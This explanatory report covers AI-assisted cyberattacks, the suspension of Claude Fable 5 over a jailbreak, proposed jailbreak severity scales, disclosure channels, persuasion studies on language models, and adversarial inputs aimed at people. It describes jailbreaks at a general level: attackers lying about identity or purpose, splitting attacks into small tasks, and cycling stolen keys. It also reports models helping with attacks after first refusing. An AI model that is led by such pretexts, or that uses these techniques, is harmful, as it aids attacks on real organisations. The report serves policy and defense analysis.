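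Technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an account used was also a poor guide. The group behind the 2025 spying campaign scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, but some low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built a system for Claude to carry out one step after another.

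These figures cover only the 832 accounts banned by Anthropic that Guru and colleagues had enough detail to classify, not all the accounts it banned. They exclude people who used open-weight models or other companies' services. The analysis also doesn't count jailbreaks, because it classifies what people did with Claude's help without recording how they got that help.

### Warnings from government agencies

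National cyber agencies can see attacks that AI companies miss, because victims report to them regardless of which model the attacker used. In a November 2026 blog post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen since September. Martin (2026) gives the details in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

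The NCSC attributes the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available software that lets AI agents carry them out, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Security professionals originally designed the software to test their own defences. One such program was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

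The agency also found that the attackers were exploiting old weaknesses and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The software makes attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. For now, it also makes them noisy and therefore easy to detect.

Cheaper attacks can do more damage even if each one is no more likely to succeed. An attack is worth a criminal's while if

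$$pV>c$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ is the payoff and $c$ is the cost. If one attack in 100 brings in $50,000, the average return is $500. An attack that needs $2,000 of skilled labour would lose money on average, but one that an AI agent can run for $50 would be profitable. Organisations that were previously not worth attacking then become targets. Anthropic makes much the same argument about its own cases.

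The NCSC's warning gives no number of incidents, so the size of the rise is unclear. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned on November 3 of a possible "unprecedented rise" in the coming months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that companies were already finding and fixing far more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. This is compatible with the NCSC's warning, because AI-assisted attacks can become more common without increasing as fast as the number of flaws discovered.

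In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their attacks.

### How much jailbreaks mattered

The companies' accounts of seven cases show how differently attackers obtained a model's help.

| Case | How attackers reached the model | Reported way past its safeguards |
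|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Stolen customer credentials | Altered services and instructions for buyers |
| 2025 extortion campaign | Accounts that Anthropic later banned | False claim to be an authorised tester |
| 2025 Chinese espionage | Accounts that Anthropic later banned | False identity and divided tasks |
| Gemini user refused help | Not stated | False claim to be in a competition |
| 2026 Russia-linked espionage | Not stated | None described |
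| ShinyHunters affiliates | Banned accounts and stolen keys | None described |
| European political hacker | Stolen keys | None described |

In the cases where the companies describe a jailbreak in any detail, the attacker lied about who they were or why they were asking. None of these cases involves the machine-optimised text that does well in some laboratory tests. Such lies take little technical skill, and better refusal training can only partly stop them from working, because real security testers make the same requests.

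There is less evidence that the lies were necessary. The best evidence in the table is Google's account of the competition pretext, in which the model first refused and then answered. Anthropic reports that the Chinese operators had to persuade Claude to take part, but it has not published the exchanges. It is unclear how much the cover story mattered in the extortion case.

Some attackers did not need to lie, because each of their requests looked legitimate. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes North Korean workers who used Claude to get and keep programming jobs at technology companies under false pretences. This was fraud rather than hacking, and 61% of the activity was ordinary work on the visible parts of websites and applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* describes Iranian hackers who used AI to look for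 official email addresses and North Korean hackers who used Gemini to profile valuable targets. A filter that blocked such requests would also hinder recruiters, journalists and sales staff.

The Chinese espionage campaign combined this approach with a false identity. Dividing an attack into small tasks counts as a jailbreak only if the safeguards should have blocked those tasks. If Claude would have done the same scan for any honest tester, the individual answer was permitted and the harm came from combining it with others, as Glukhov and colleagues argue can happen with harmless answers. Account-level monitoring is the better defence in that case.

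A model's safeguards usually still apply when someone uses a stolen key, but stolen keys can make it easier to find a jailbreak. A developer might ban an ordinary user after a dozen suspicious prompts, but someone with a supply of stolen keys can switch to another and keep trying.

The NCSC's warning is good evidence that attackers are also using open-weight models, but the agency mentions these models alongside resold access and does not say which is more common. Company reports can't show this either, because developers have no record of what people do with a model on their own computers.

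Blocking a jailbreak may also just send the attacker to another model. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes an example from biology, in which researchers tried to alter a mosquito-borne virus for a military institute. Claude blocked the most sensitive requests, and the platform the researchers were using sent those requests to a rival model with weaker safeguards.

Jailbreaks therefore seem to have mattered most where attackers wanted a leading commercial model to carry out the attack itself, as in the 2025 espionage campaign. Better resistance to cover stories might have stopped or delayed that operation. It would not have affected attacks run on altered open-weight models, and it would probably have done little about the many requests that a developer would allow from any other user.

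### Cases chosen by the companies

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that decide which cases to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that Anthropic's report has no broader figures for the scale of misuse. Readers therefore can't tell how often operations like the Russian one happen.

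The companies also have an interest in how the cases look, because an account of a model breaking into dozens of organisations advertises both the model's ability and the company's vigilance. In its 2026 report, Anthropic also accuses its competitors of misconduct. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes the company's claim that seven laboratories in China, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, copied Claude's outputs to train their own models.

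But publishing these cases is also bad publicity for Anthropic, since it is likely to lead to headlines about Claude helping criminals and spies. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works on security at Google, warned that companies will stop sharing such cases unless someone rewards or requires it. Anthropic also included details that make its cases less dramatic. It reported in 2025 that Claude had invented findings, and noted in 2026 that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious compromises.

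Outsiders can check part of the evidence, which is a stronger reply to the criticism. The 2026 report includes indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of attackers' servers, that other security teams can search for in their own records. Martin contrasts this with similar reporting from OpenAI, which lacks such indicators. Microsoft had also investigated part of the Russian operation and, in July, two months before Anthropic's report, published findings that linked the activity to a subgroup of Midnight Blizzard.

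The earlier reports are harder to check because Anthropic shared the indicators from the extortion campaign only with partners and included none in its report on the Chinese espionage campaign.

Even good indicators can only confirm that an attack took place and suggest who was behind it. They can't confirm that Claude did 80% of the work or that a false identity got it to help, because the evidence for both is in conversations that Anthropic holds. An independent reviewer could test how much jailbreaks mattered by reading a random sample of conversations from banned accounts and counting how often Claude refused before it helped.

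## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the grading of jailbreaks

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government responded to a reported jailbreak by ordering the company to stop foreign nationals from using the model. The government lifted the order on June 30. In the meantime, Anthropic and US officials disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and the industry had no common scale for judging it.

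### The order and the return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 together with Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model. Researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service offers Claude to customers, then got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), officials heard that researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model too. The Commerce Department stepped in after Anthropic failed to patch the jailbreak and take Fable 5 offline straight away.

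The department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology to other countries. Its order covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company received the order at 5:21 pm. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

*US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US government had apparently never before made a company withdraw an AI product already on sale. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

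On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that weeks of negotiation had produced "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

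### How serious was the jailbreak?

The government has made little of its case public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the order did not explain the national security concern in any detail, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. CNAS quotes the administration as saying the report of the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". The source's credibility is a reason to believe the jailbreak worked, but it does not show how much damage the jailbreak could do.

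Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak provided no uplift, because an attacker could get the same help from weaker models. It found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the flaws in Amazon's report. All eight models it tried on the exploit demonstration could produce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

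These tests are good evidence that the results in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about the technique. The Amazon researchers might have tried it on code with easy flaws, and it might also have worked on code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find. Testing it on harder code would show whether it does. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but describes no such test in its public account. It also doesn't say whether the weaker models had to search the same amount of code, which matters because recognising a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding it in a large program.

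The exploit demonstration is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own rules. The company classes finding flaws that other models can find as low-risk, but exploit development as high-risk, and it aims to block the latter. Its June 12 statement mentions only a few minor, known flaws, and it first mentioned the demonstration in its June 30 account. Anthropic still described everything in the report as routine defensive work. That could be right, because defenders often write a short demonstration to prove that a flaw is real, but an outsider would have to see the code to judge.

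One outside expert who saw Amazon's report, Luta Security chief executive Katie Moussouris, considered the official reaction "way out of line" with what the researchers had found, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic had chosen to share the report with her, so her review wasn't fully independent, but she built Microsoft's first bug bounty and has long experience of judging such reports.

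There was also evidence that skilled attackers could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic emphasised that thousands of hours of testing before launch had produced no universal jailbreak. CNAS points out that, according to the model's documentation, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks by AI agents within days. Both accounts can be true if the institute's jailbreak was too narrow to count as universal, but a narrow jailbreak that keeps working through a long task may still be enough for some attacks.

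Anthropic also argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled a model over each one would halt almost all new releases. This is a strong objection to a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall, but it is less persuasive against a rule that takes into account which abilities the safeguards restrict. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards, so officials had some reason to worry more about a jailbreak of Fable 5 than about a similar jailbreak of a weaker model.

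### A fix that sends the question to another model

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new safety classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company expects any answer in the remaining cases to lack the detail an attacker would need. The 99% figure applies only to that technique.

The classifier also produces more false positives in ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that users had already complained at launch that Fable 5 was too restrictive. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase in false positives, so outsiders can't weigh it against the new classifier's benefit.

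Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the flaws described in Amazon's report without a jailbreak. Someone who repeated Amazon's test might therefore get much the same answers. The new classifier adds little safety and mostly inconveniences honest programmers if Anthropic was right about the technique. It does more good if officials were right to fear that the technique could unlock Fable 5's strongest abilities, because Opus 4.8 lacks them.

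Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is the most favourable judgment attributed to US officials, but Anthropic made it public without giving any figures. It is also hard to reconcile with the department's order, which shut the model down while the earlier safeguards were in place. FAR.AI's July test found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, but it took place after the change and did not compare the two versions.

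### Five levels from four scores

A common scale would have made it easier to say exactly what the disagreement in June was about, though it would not have settled what the government should do. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos models to secure software. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, which run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

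The level depends on scores for four properties of the jailbreak:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models. The top score, 4, is for help at the level of an expert, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if the model mixes good answers with bad ones and the attacker needs expertise to tell them apart.
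- **Breadth** is how many kinds of target or task the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort an attacker who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack. It concerns skill with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept secret, scores zero.

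If $C$, $B$, $W$ and $D$ are the scores for capability gain, breadth, weaponization and discoverability, the provisional level is

$$L=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } C=0\\ f(C+B+W+D) & \text{if } C>0\end{cases}$$

where $f$ converts the total into a level. When capability gain is above zero, the developer can raise the provisional level but cannot lower it. One reason to raise it would be that a narrow jailbreak had revealed a critical new flaw in widely used software. Others are that the developer has no quick fix, or that the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another one.

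Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger. Suppose one more point on any axis makes a jailbreak $k$ times as dangerous. The combined danger is then proportional to

$$k^C\times k^B\times k^W\times k^D=k^{C+B+W+D}$$

so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the dangers. If $k$ is 2, a jailbreak with a total of 12 is 16 times as dangerous as one with a total of 8. Anthropic describes its scale only as "logarithmic in spirit" and does not give a value for $k$. The special rule for $C=0$ is necessary because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new should count as harmless however easy it is to use, and a sum could not otherwise produce that result.

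Two jailbreaks can get the same total for different reasons. Suppose every axis ran from 0 to 4. A technique that gives expert-level help but is known to only one trusted researcher might score $4+2+2+0=8$. Another that gives slight help but is widely shared online might score $1+2+1+4=8$. The developer needs to patch the public one at once but can fix the secret one quietly. Anyone responding to a report therefore needs the separate scores as well as the level.

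### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that much business software used. The flaw became public in December 2021. In the hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell that month, when no other tool can. The jailbreak has a high capability gain because the attacker learns of a way into systems around the world that nobody else knows about.

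Now suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find the same flaw. The model does the same thing as in the earlier case, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. Scoring stops there, and the jailbreak is graded CJS-0.

This is an important difference from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws. Log4Shell has a CVSS base score of 10 out of 10, which doesn't fall as scanners get better at detecting the flaw. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposed scale with CVSS and two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how urgently to act. Security teams adopted EPSS and SSVC partly because a severity score alone is a poor guide to which flaw to fix first.

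Measuring against current tools makes sense for a developer deciding what to fix, because blocking help that attackers can get elsewhere does little for the public. But if one company releases a powerful hacking model with weak safeguards, similar jailbreaks of every other model become less severe on the scale, even though attackers are better off.

It also doesn't settle which tools count as "widely available". FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would cost an attacker between $102 and $206. A developer could argue that help from a jailbroken Grok is part of the baseline, and a critic could reply that a model's blocked abilities shouldn't count as available.

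The Fable 5 dispute was largely about whether weaker models could match everything the jailbreak made possible. If they could, its capability gain was zero and it belonged at CJS-0, however easy it was to use. If the jailbreak also let Fable 5 find flaws that other models missed, the gain was above zero and the other scores would count.

### A rival scale and the Forum's version

CNAS proposed a different scale on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. The CNAS scale also has four axes, most of which correspond to those in Anthropic's draft.

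| What the axis measures | Anthropic's draft | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of the help unblocked | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Range of requests it works on | Breadth | Universality |
| Number of people who could get it | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Effort needed to turn it into an attack | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Whether it lasts through long conversations and agents' tasks | No separate axis | Depth |

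Depth is a useful addition to the grading because a jailbreak that works on many subjects may still stop working after one forbidden answer. Such a jailbreak would have been of little use to the attackers in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which Claude worked through long sequences of tasks with little supervision.

The main difference is who would use the scale. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to run a standing process that receives reports, reproduces each jailbreak and tests it on models from across the industry. The government would then base its response on the results. It could have the developer patch the jailbreak, restrict the model to users with verified identities or, in the worst case, cut off public access. It could also help protect the systems that attackers were likely to target. Such a process could have independently checked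 Anthropic's claim about weaker models before the Commerce Department acted. The NSA would have had a conflict of interest, however, because it gathers intelligence partly by exploiting software flaws.

Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that sets out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. After the suspension, it promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to share new safeguards for testing.

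In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, likens it to CVSS and says it grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These correspond closely to capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization in Anthropic's draft, so the new system seems to keep the core of that scale. The wider backing may be the more important change, because OpenAI was not among the partners that Anthropic named in June, and a scale that only some of the leading companies used could not make their reports comparable.

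### Companies that grade their own failures

Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcomed Anthropic's draft but objected to how companies grade jailbreaks. Developers usually judge reports themselves, often by criteria outsiders can't see, and one company may treat a flaw as very severe while another considers it minor. A developer that advertises how well its model withstood testing also has a reason to play down a successful attack.

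The rule that nobody may lower a CJS level only partly answers this objection, because the developer can still choose low initial scores. Capability gain is the easiest score to understate, since it depends on a comparison that the developer usually makes itself. The Forum's proposal came three months after Barton-Cooper and Gleave's essay, but the conflict of interest remains if its member companies still score reports about their own models.

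Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria in enough detail for an expert to apply them. They also want an independent expert to hear appeals. A company would need its leadership's approval to overrule the expert, and published statistics would include each such decision. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and could gain from a larger role for outsiders. But developers dispute FAR.AI's severity ratings and set their own timetables for fixes, even though it has unusually good contacts at these companies.

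### Reporting a jailbreak

Someone who finds a jailbreak may have no good way to report it. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave surveyed the options in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks, but researchers must be accepted and sign a confidentiality agreement to take part. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even those it has already fixed. It is also unclear whether participants may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

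Some secrecy is necessary, because a criminal could use a published jailbreak before the developer fixed it. In ordinary software security, researchers addressed this risk by agreeing to wait a few months before publishing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar compromise: the prompts and harmful answers stay secret, but the researcher can describe the finding in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a set period has passed.

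The Fable 5 suspension led Anthropic to open a different channel for reporting jailbreaks related to hacking. Anyone can report one through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne without signing a confidentiality agreement, though Anthropic does not pay for reports. They can tell other affected companies about the jailbreak, and they can publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast with the weapons bounty to outside pressure, since the government had just shut down Fable 5 over a hacking jailbreak. Part of the difference may have a better reason, which is that software makers can repair a flaw after it becomes public, but nobody can withdraw instructions for a weapon. That justifies keeping the instructions secret, but not hiding the fact that a model gave them.

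Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and relies on reporting tools within its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that they could complain about a particular answer but could not describe a jailbreak method. They also dispute Google's reason, because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

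A company that provides an email address may still not give a substantive reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI a report of a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. This is one case, but few chatbot failures are more serious. Companies may be reluctant to answer because a written record that they knew about a danger could help someone sue them for negligence.

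Companies exchange some information privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *Progress Update* says that members have shared collections of jailbreaks under the agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use it.

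They also propose an independent clearinghouse, which would take one report, grade it and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. It would be based on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the centre's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and depends on AI companies being willing to respond.

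### Legal protection for outside testers

Testing a jailbreak usually means asking for something that the developer's terms forbid. A researcher who does so without permission risks losing their account and may risk a lawsuit. Many software companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who look for flaws in good faith and report them. But these promises often cover only the flaws that a company's reporting programme accepts, so they may not protect someone who reports a jailbreak if the programme excludes jailbreaks.

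Longpre and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI developers should offer safe harbours covering a broad range of flaws, along with standard report forms and a way to pass reports between companies. Without protection, the most cautious researchers may not test, while people who don't mind breaking the rules keep testing. Some researchers who find a jailbreak publish it on social media, which warns the public but also makes the jailbreak available to attackers.

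A safe harbour could protect only people who report their findings promptly, keep harmful answers private and never use them against a real target. Those conditions would exclude an attacker who claimed to be a researcher, as several of those caught by Anthropic and Google did. The developer could still block suspicious requests and investigate the account.

### The release pause of November 2026

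Anthropic had released Fable 5 with an unusually wide safety margin and then adjusted the filters while people were using it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Waiting spares users a period of excessive false positives and gives testers more time to find jailbreaks before criminals can try them. The pause does not affect models already in use or those from other companies. Because it is voluntary, Anthropic decides when its filters are good enough.

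## Whether people can be steered in similar ways

In several reported cyberattacks, a model helped after the attacker lied about who they were or why they were asking, much as a con artist lies to a person. If lies that deceive people also work on models, methods for jailbreaking models might work on people. Researchers have tested parts of this idea with altered images, simple games, brain recordings and conversations about politics.

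### Human persuasion used on models

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini with seven principles of persuasion, including authority and liking, that the psychologist Robert Cialdini had described in people. They asked the model to insult the user or explain how to make a restricted substance, and compared each persuasive request with a similar one that lacked the principle. Across 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from about 33% to 72%.

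*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) was a harder follow-up test, on three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers asked about six regulated substances and ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, principle and version of the request, or 126,000 in all. Average compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, although two of the increases were not statistically significant.

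The 16-point rise is an average of increases that ranged from 7 to 36 points for individual principles, and without the largest it would be about 12. The researchers warn against ranking the principles, because the results also depended on how they worded each one. They also chose substances that the models only sometimes refused to discuss, so the study is weak evidence about requests that a model almost always refuses. The judge checked whether an answer contained specific details but not whether the chemistry was right.

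Meincke and colleagues don't know why persuasion works on models. Their best explanation is that models learn from human writing, in which people often defer to experts and return favours, and that people then reward the models for being polite and cooperative. This would explain why human persuasion works on models, but it gives no reason to expect that methods that work on models will work on people, since people haven't learned to imitate models.

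### What a human jailbreak would have to do

Advertising, propaganda and fraud already change what people think, so the idea of a human jailbreak is only useful if it means something narrower. A close analogue would be an input that someone finds by systematic search and that reliably produces a mental state of their choosing, such as a belief or a desire, against the person's interests. It would also have to work on most people. If $P(s\mid x,h)$ is the probability that input $x$ produces mental state $s$ in person $h$, the last two requirements are that

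$$P(s\mid x,h)\ge r$$

for at least a share $u$ of people. With $r$ and $u$ both set at 0.75, the input would have to work at least three times in four on at least three-quarters of people.

An average can't show whether an input meets this standard. Suppose people choose between two options at random, and an input raises the share choosing one of them from 50% to 55%. The input may have made everyone slightly more likely to choose that option, or it may have completely controlled one person in ten and had no effect on the rest.

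Finding such an input would be much harder than finding a jailbreak for a model. Testing 10,000 prompts on a model that takes five seconds to answer would take about eight minutes with 100 conversations running at once. One person responding at the same speed would need almost 14 hours without a break. A model can also start each conversation with no memory of the last attempt, whereas a person remembers failed attempts and may become suspicious. Users of the same model version interact with identical copies, so a prompt that works for one user will often work for others. An input that works on one person may not work on another, because people differ in what they know, want and fear.

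Attackers can also inspect an open-weight model and calculate how a small change to the input will affect the output, but nobody has that kind of access to a human brain.

Large online platforms have some of these advantages, because they can test messages on millions of people and keep the most effective ones. But they can't reset anyone, and even the best message may have only a small effect on each person. Researchers have also worked around the problem by searching for inputs that affect a computer model of some human ability, then testing those inputs on people.

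### Altered images

A small, calculated change to a photograph can make an image-recognition model mistake a cat for a dog, even though a person still sees a cat. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues looked for changes that would also affect people. They altered each image to fool ten models at once, because a change that fools many models is more likely to fool another. They also blurred the models' input to imitate the human eye.

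The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by patterns that interrupted their processing of it. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered images than on the originals. To check whether the alterations simply made the images harder to see, the researchers also showed images with the added pattern turned upside down. Twenty-two of the 35 people were less accurate when the pattern was upright than when it was upside down.

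In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an altered picture of an aeroplane. They chose the label favoured by the alteration more often than chance, which is better evidence that the alteration influenced what they saw.

The short viewing time mattered because, according to Elsayed and colleagues, the changes were generally too small to alter the answer of someone with no time limit. The researchers suggest that people with more time may benefit from feedback connections in the brain, which the models lacked.

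*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that when people saw the images briefly, the alterations raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down control. This doesn't seem to be an independent replication, because the two papers share several authors and report the same number of participants, both overall and for each pair of labels.

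Their other experiments were new and had no time limit. Participants saw two slightly different versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. No pixel differed from the original by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. In three experiments with 389, 396 and 389 people, participants chose the version the models favoured about 54% of the time in one and 56% in the other two, where chance would give 50%.

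These results show that people are sensitive to some of the same patterns as the models. They don't show that an altered photograph can make someone with plenty of time see the wrong object, because neither choice contradicted what was in the picture. The bias is too small to notice in one person's ordinary behaviour. A researcher would need about 540 choices from the same person for an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 6 percentage points.

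Dujmović and colleagues, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, are more sceptical that people and models respond alike to such images. They found that agreement between the two was weak, varied widely from person to person and image to image, and fell almost to chance when they controlled for details of the experiment. Some participants seemed to guess from superficial features, such as colour. This criticism applies less to the experiments with paired photographs, since both versions came from the same original and looked nearly identical. The findings are still a good reason not to assume that an image which fools a model will affect a person.

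### An opponent trained to steer choices

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained an AI opponent to influence people in three games. They first trained a neural network to predict how people play, then let the opponent practise on that network before testing it on people. They did this because training the opponent directly on people would have taken too long and required too many games.

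In one game, people chose between two squares and learned after each choice whether it had earned a reward. The opponent tried to make them prefer one target square, though it had to assign 25 rewards to each. By controlling when the rewards were available, it got 157 people to choose the target 70% of the time, slightly less than the 76.4% it had achieved against the simulated players. The researchers compared the 70% with the even split that equal rewards might suggest, not with a separate group who played without the opponent.

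In another game, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The opponent chose the order of the shapes without seeing how anyone responded, which makes this the game most like a ready-made jailbreak prompt. The 139 people who played against it made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 trials, only about two more than the average of 9.5 when the order was random.

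The remaining game was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person decided how much to invest with the opponent, the investment was tripled, and the opponent chose how much to return. An opponent trained to earn as much as possible made significantly more from 209 people than one trained for fairness made from 155 others. The opponent trained for fairness left a smaller gap between its earnings and the person's, so the same method can also help people cooperate.

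The study meets more of the conditions for a human jailbreak than the image experiments, because the researchers chose a behaviour in advance and trained a system to produce it. But this opponent controlled nearly everything the players learned about the game, and the players' choices were often a sensible response to the rewards they received. A preference for one square is also very different from a lasting belief. The opponent's goal clearly conflicted with the player's interests in only one of the three games, the one about trust.

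The opponent also depended on a good model of the player it was steering. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained an opponent against a standard learning algorithm and then tested it on simulated human players, the players chose the target option only 58.1% of the time.

### Images and sentences chosen for their effect on the brain

Other researchers have used AI models to change brain activity through what an animal or person sees. In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo matched neurons in V4, a visual area of monkeys' brains, to parts of an image-recognition model, then used the model to design images to activate particular neurons. According to an MIT press release reproduced by Neuroscience News, *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, the chosen neurons were about 40% more active than when the monkeys saw natural images. The researchers could also strongly activate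 most of the neurons tested one at a time, with little effect on those around them.

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) did something similar with sentences in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner that measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. The researchers used these scans and GPT-2 XL, an early language model, to build a system that predicts how strongly the brain's language areas will respond to a sentence. They then searched about 1.8 million sentences and picked 250 that the system predicted would produce a very strong response and 250 that it predicted would produce a very weak one.

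In three new people, the first group of sentences produced a response 85.7% higher than ordinary sentences did, and the second group a response 97.5% lower. The researchers then tested four more people with most of the same sentences, but presented them in blocks of a single type. The differences fell to 12.9% higher and 56.6% lower. The direction of the effect therefore looks reliable, but its size depended heavily on the method, and the tests involved very few people.

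The 97.5% reduction refers to the extra activity caused by reading a sentence, so it doesn't mean that the language areas stopped working. The sentences that drew weak responses were plain and easy, such as "We were sitting on the couch," while those that drew strong responses tended to be surprising or slightly ungrammatical. In effect, the system had learned which sentences take more work to read. The study did not test whether the sentences changed what anyone believed, wanted or felt.

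The MIT researchers hope to extend their work on vision to a brain region that feeds into the amygdala, which helps process emotions, and suggest that this might eventually help treat depression. Controlling emotions would be much closer to jailbreaking a human than controlling V4 is, but the 2019 experiment did not attempt it.

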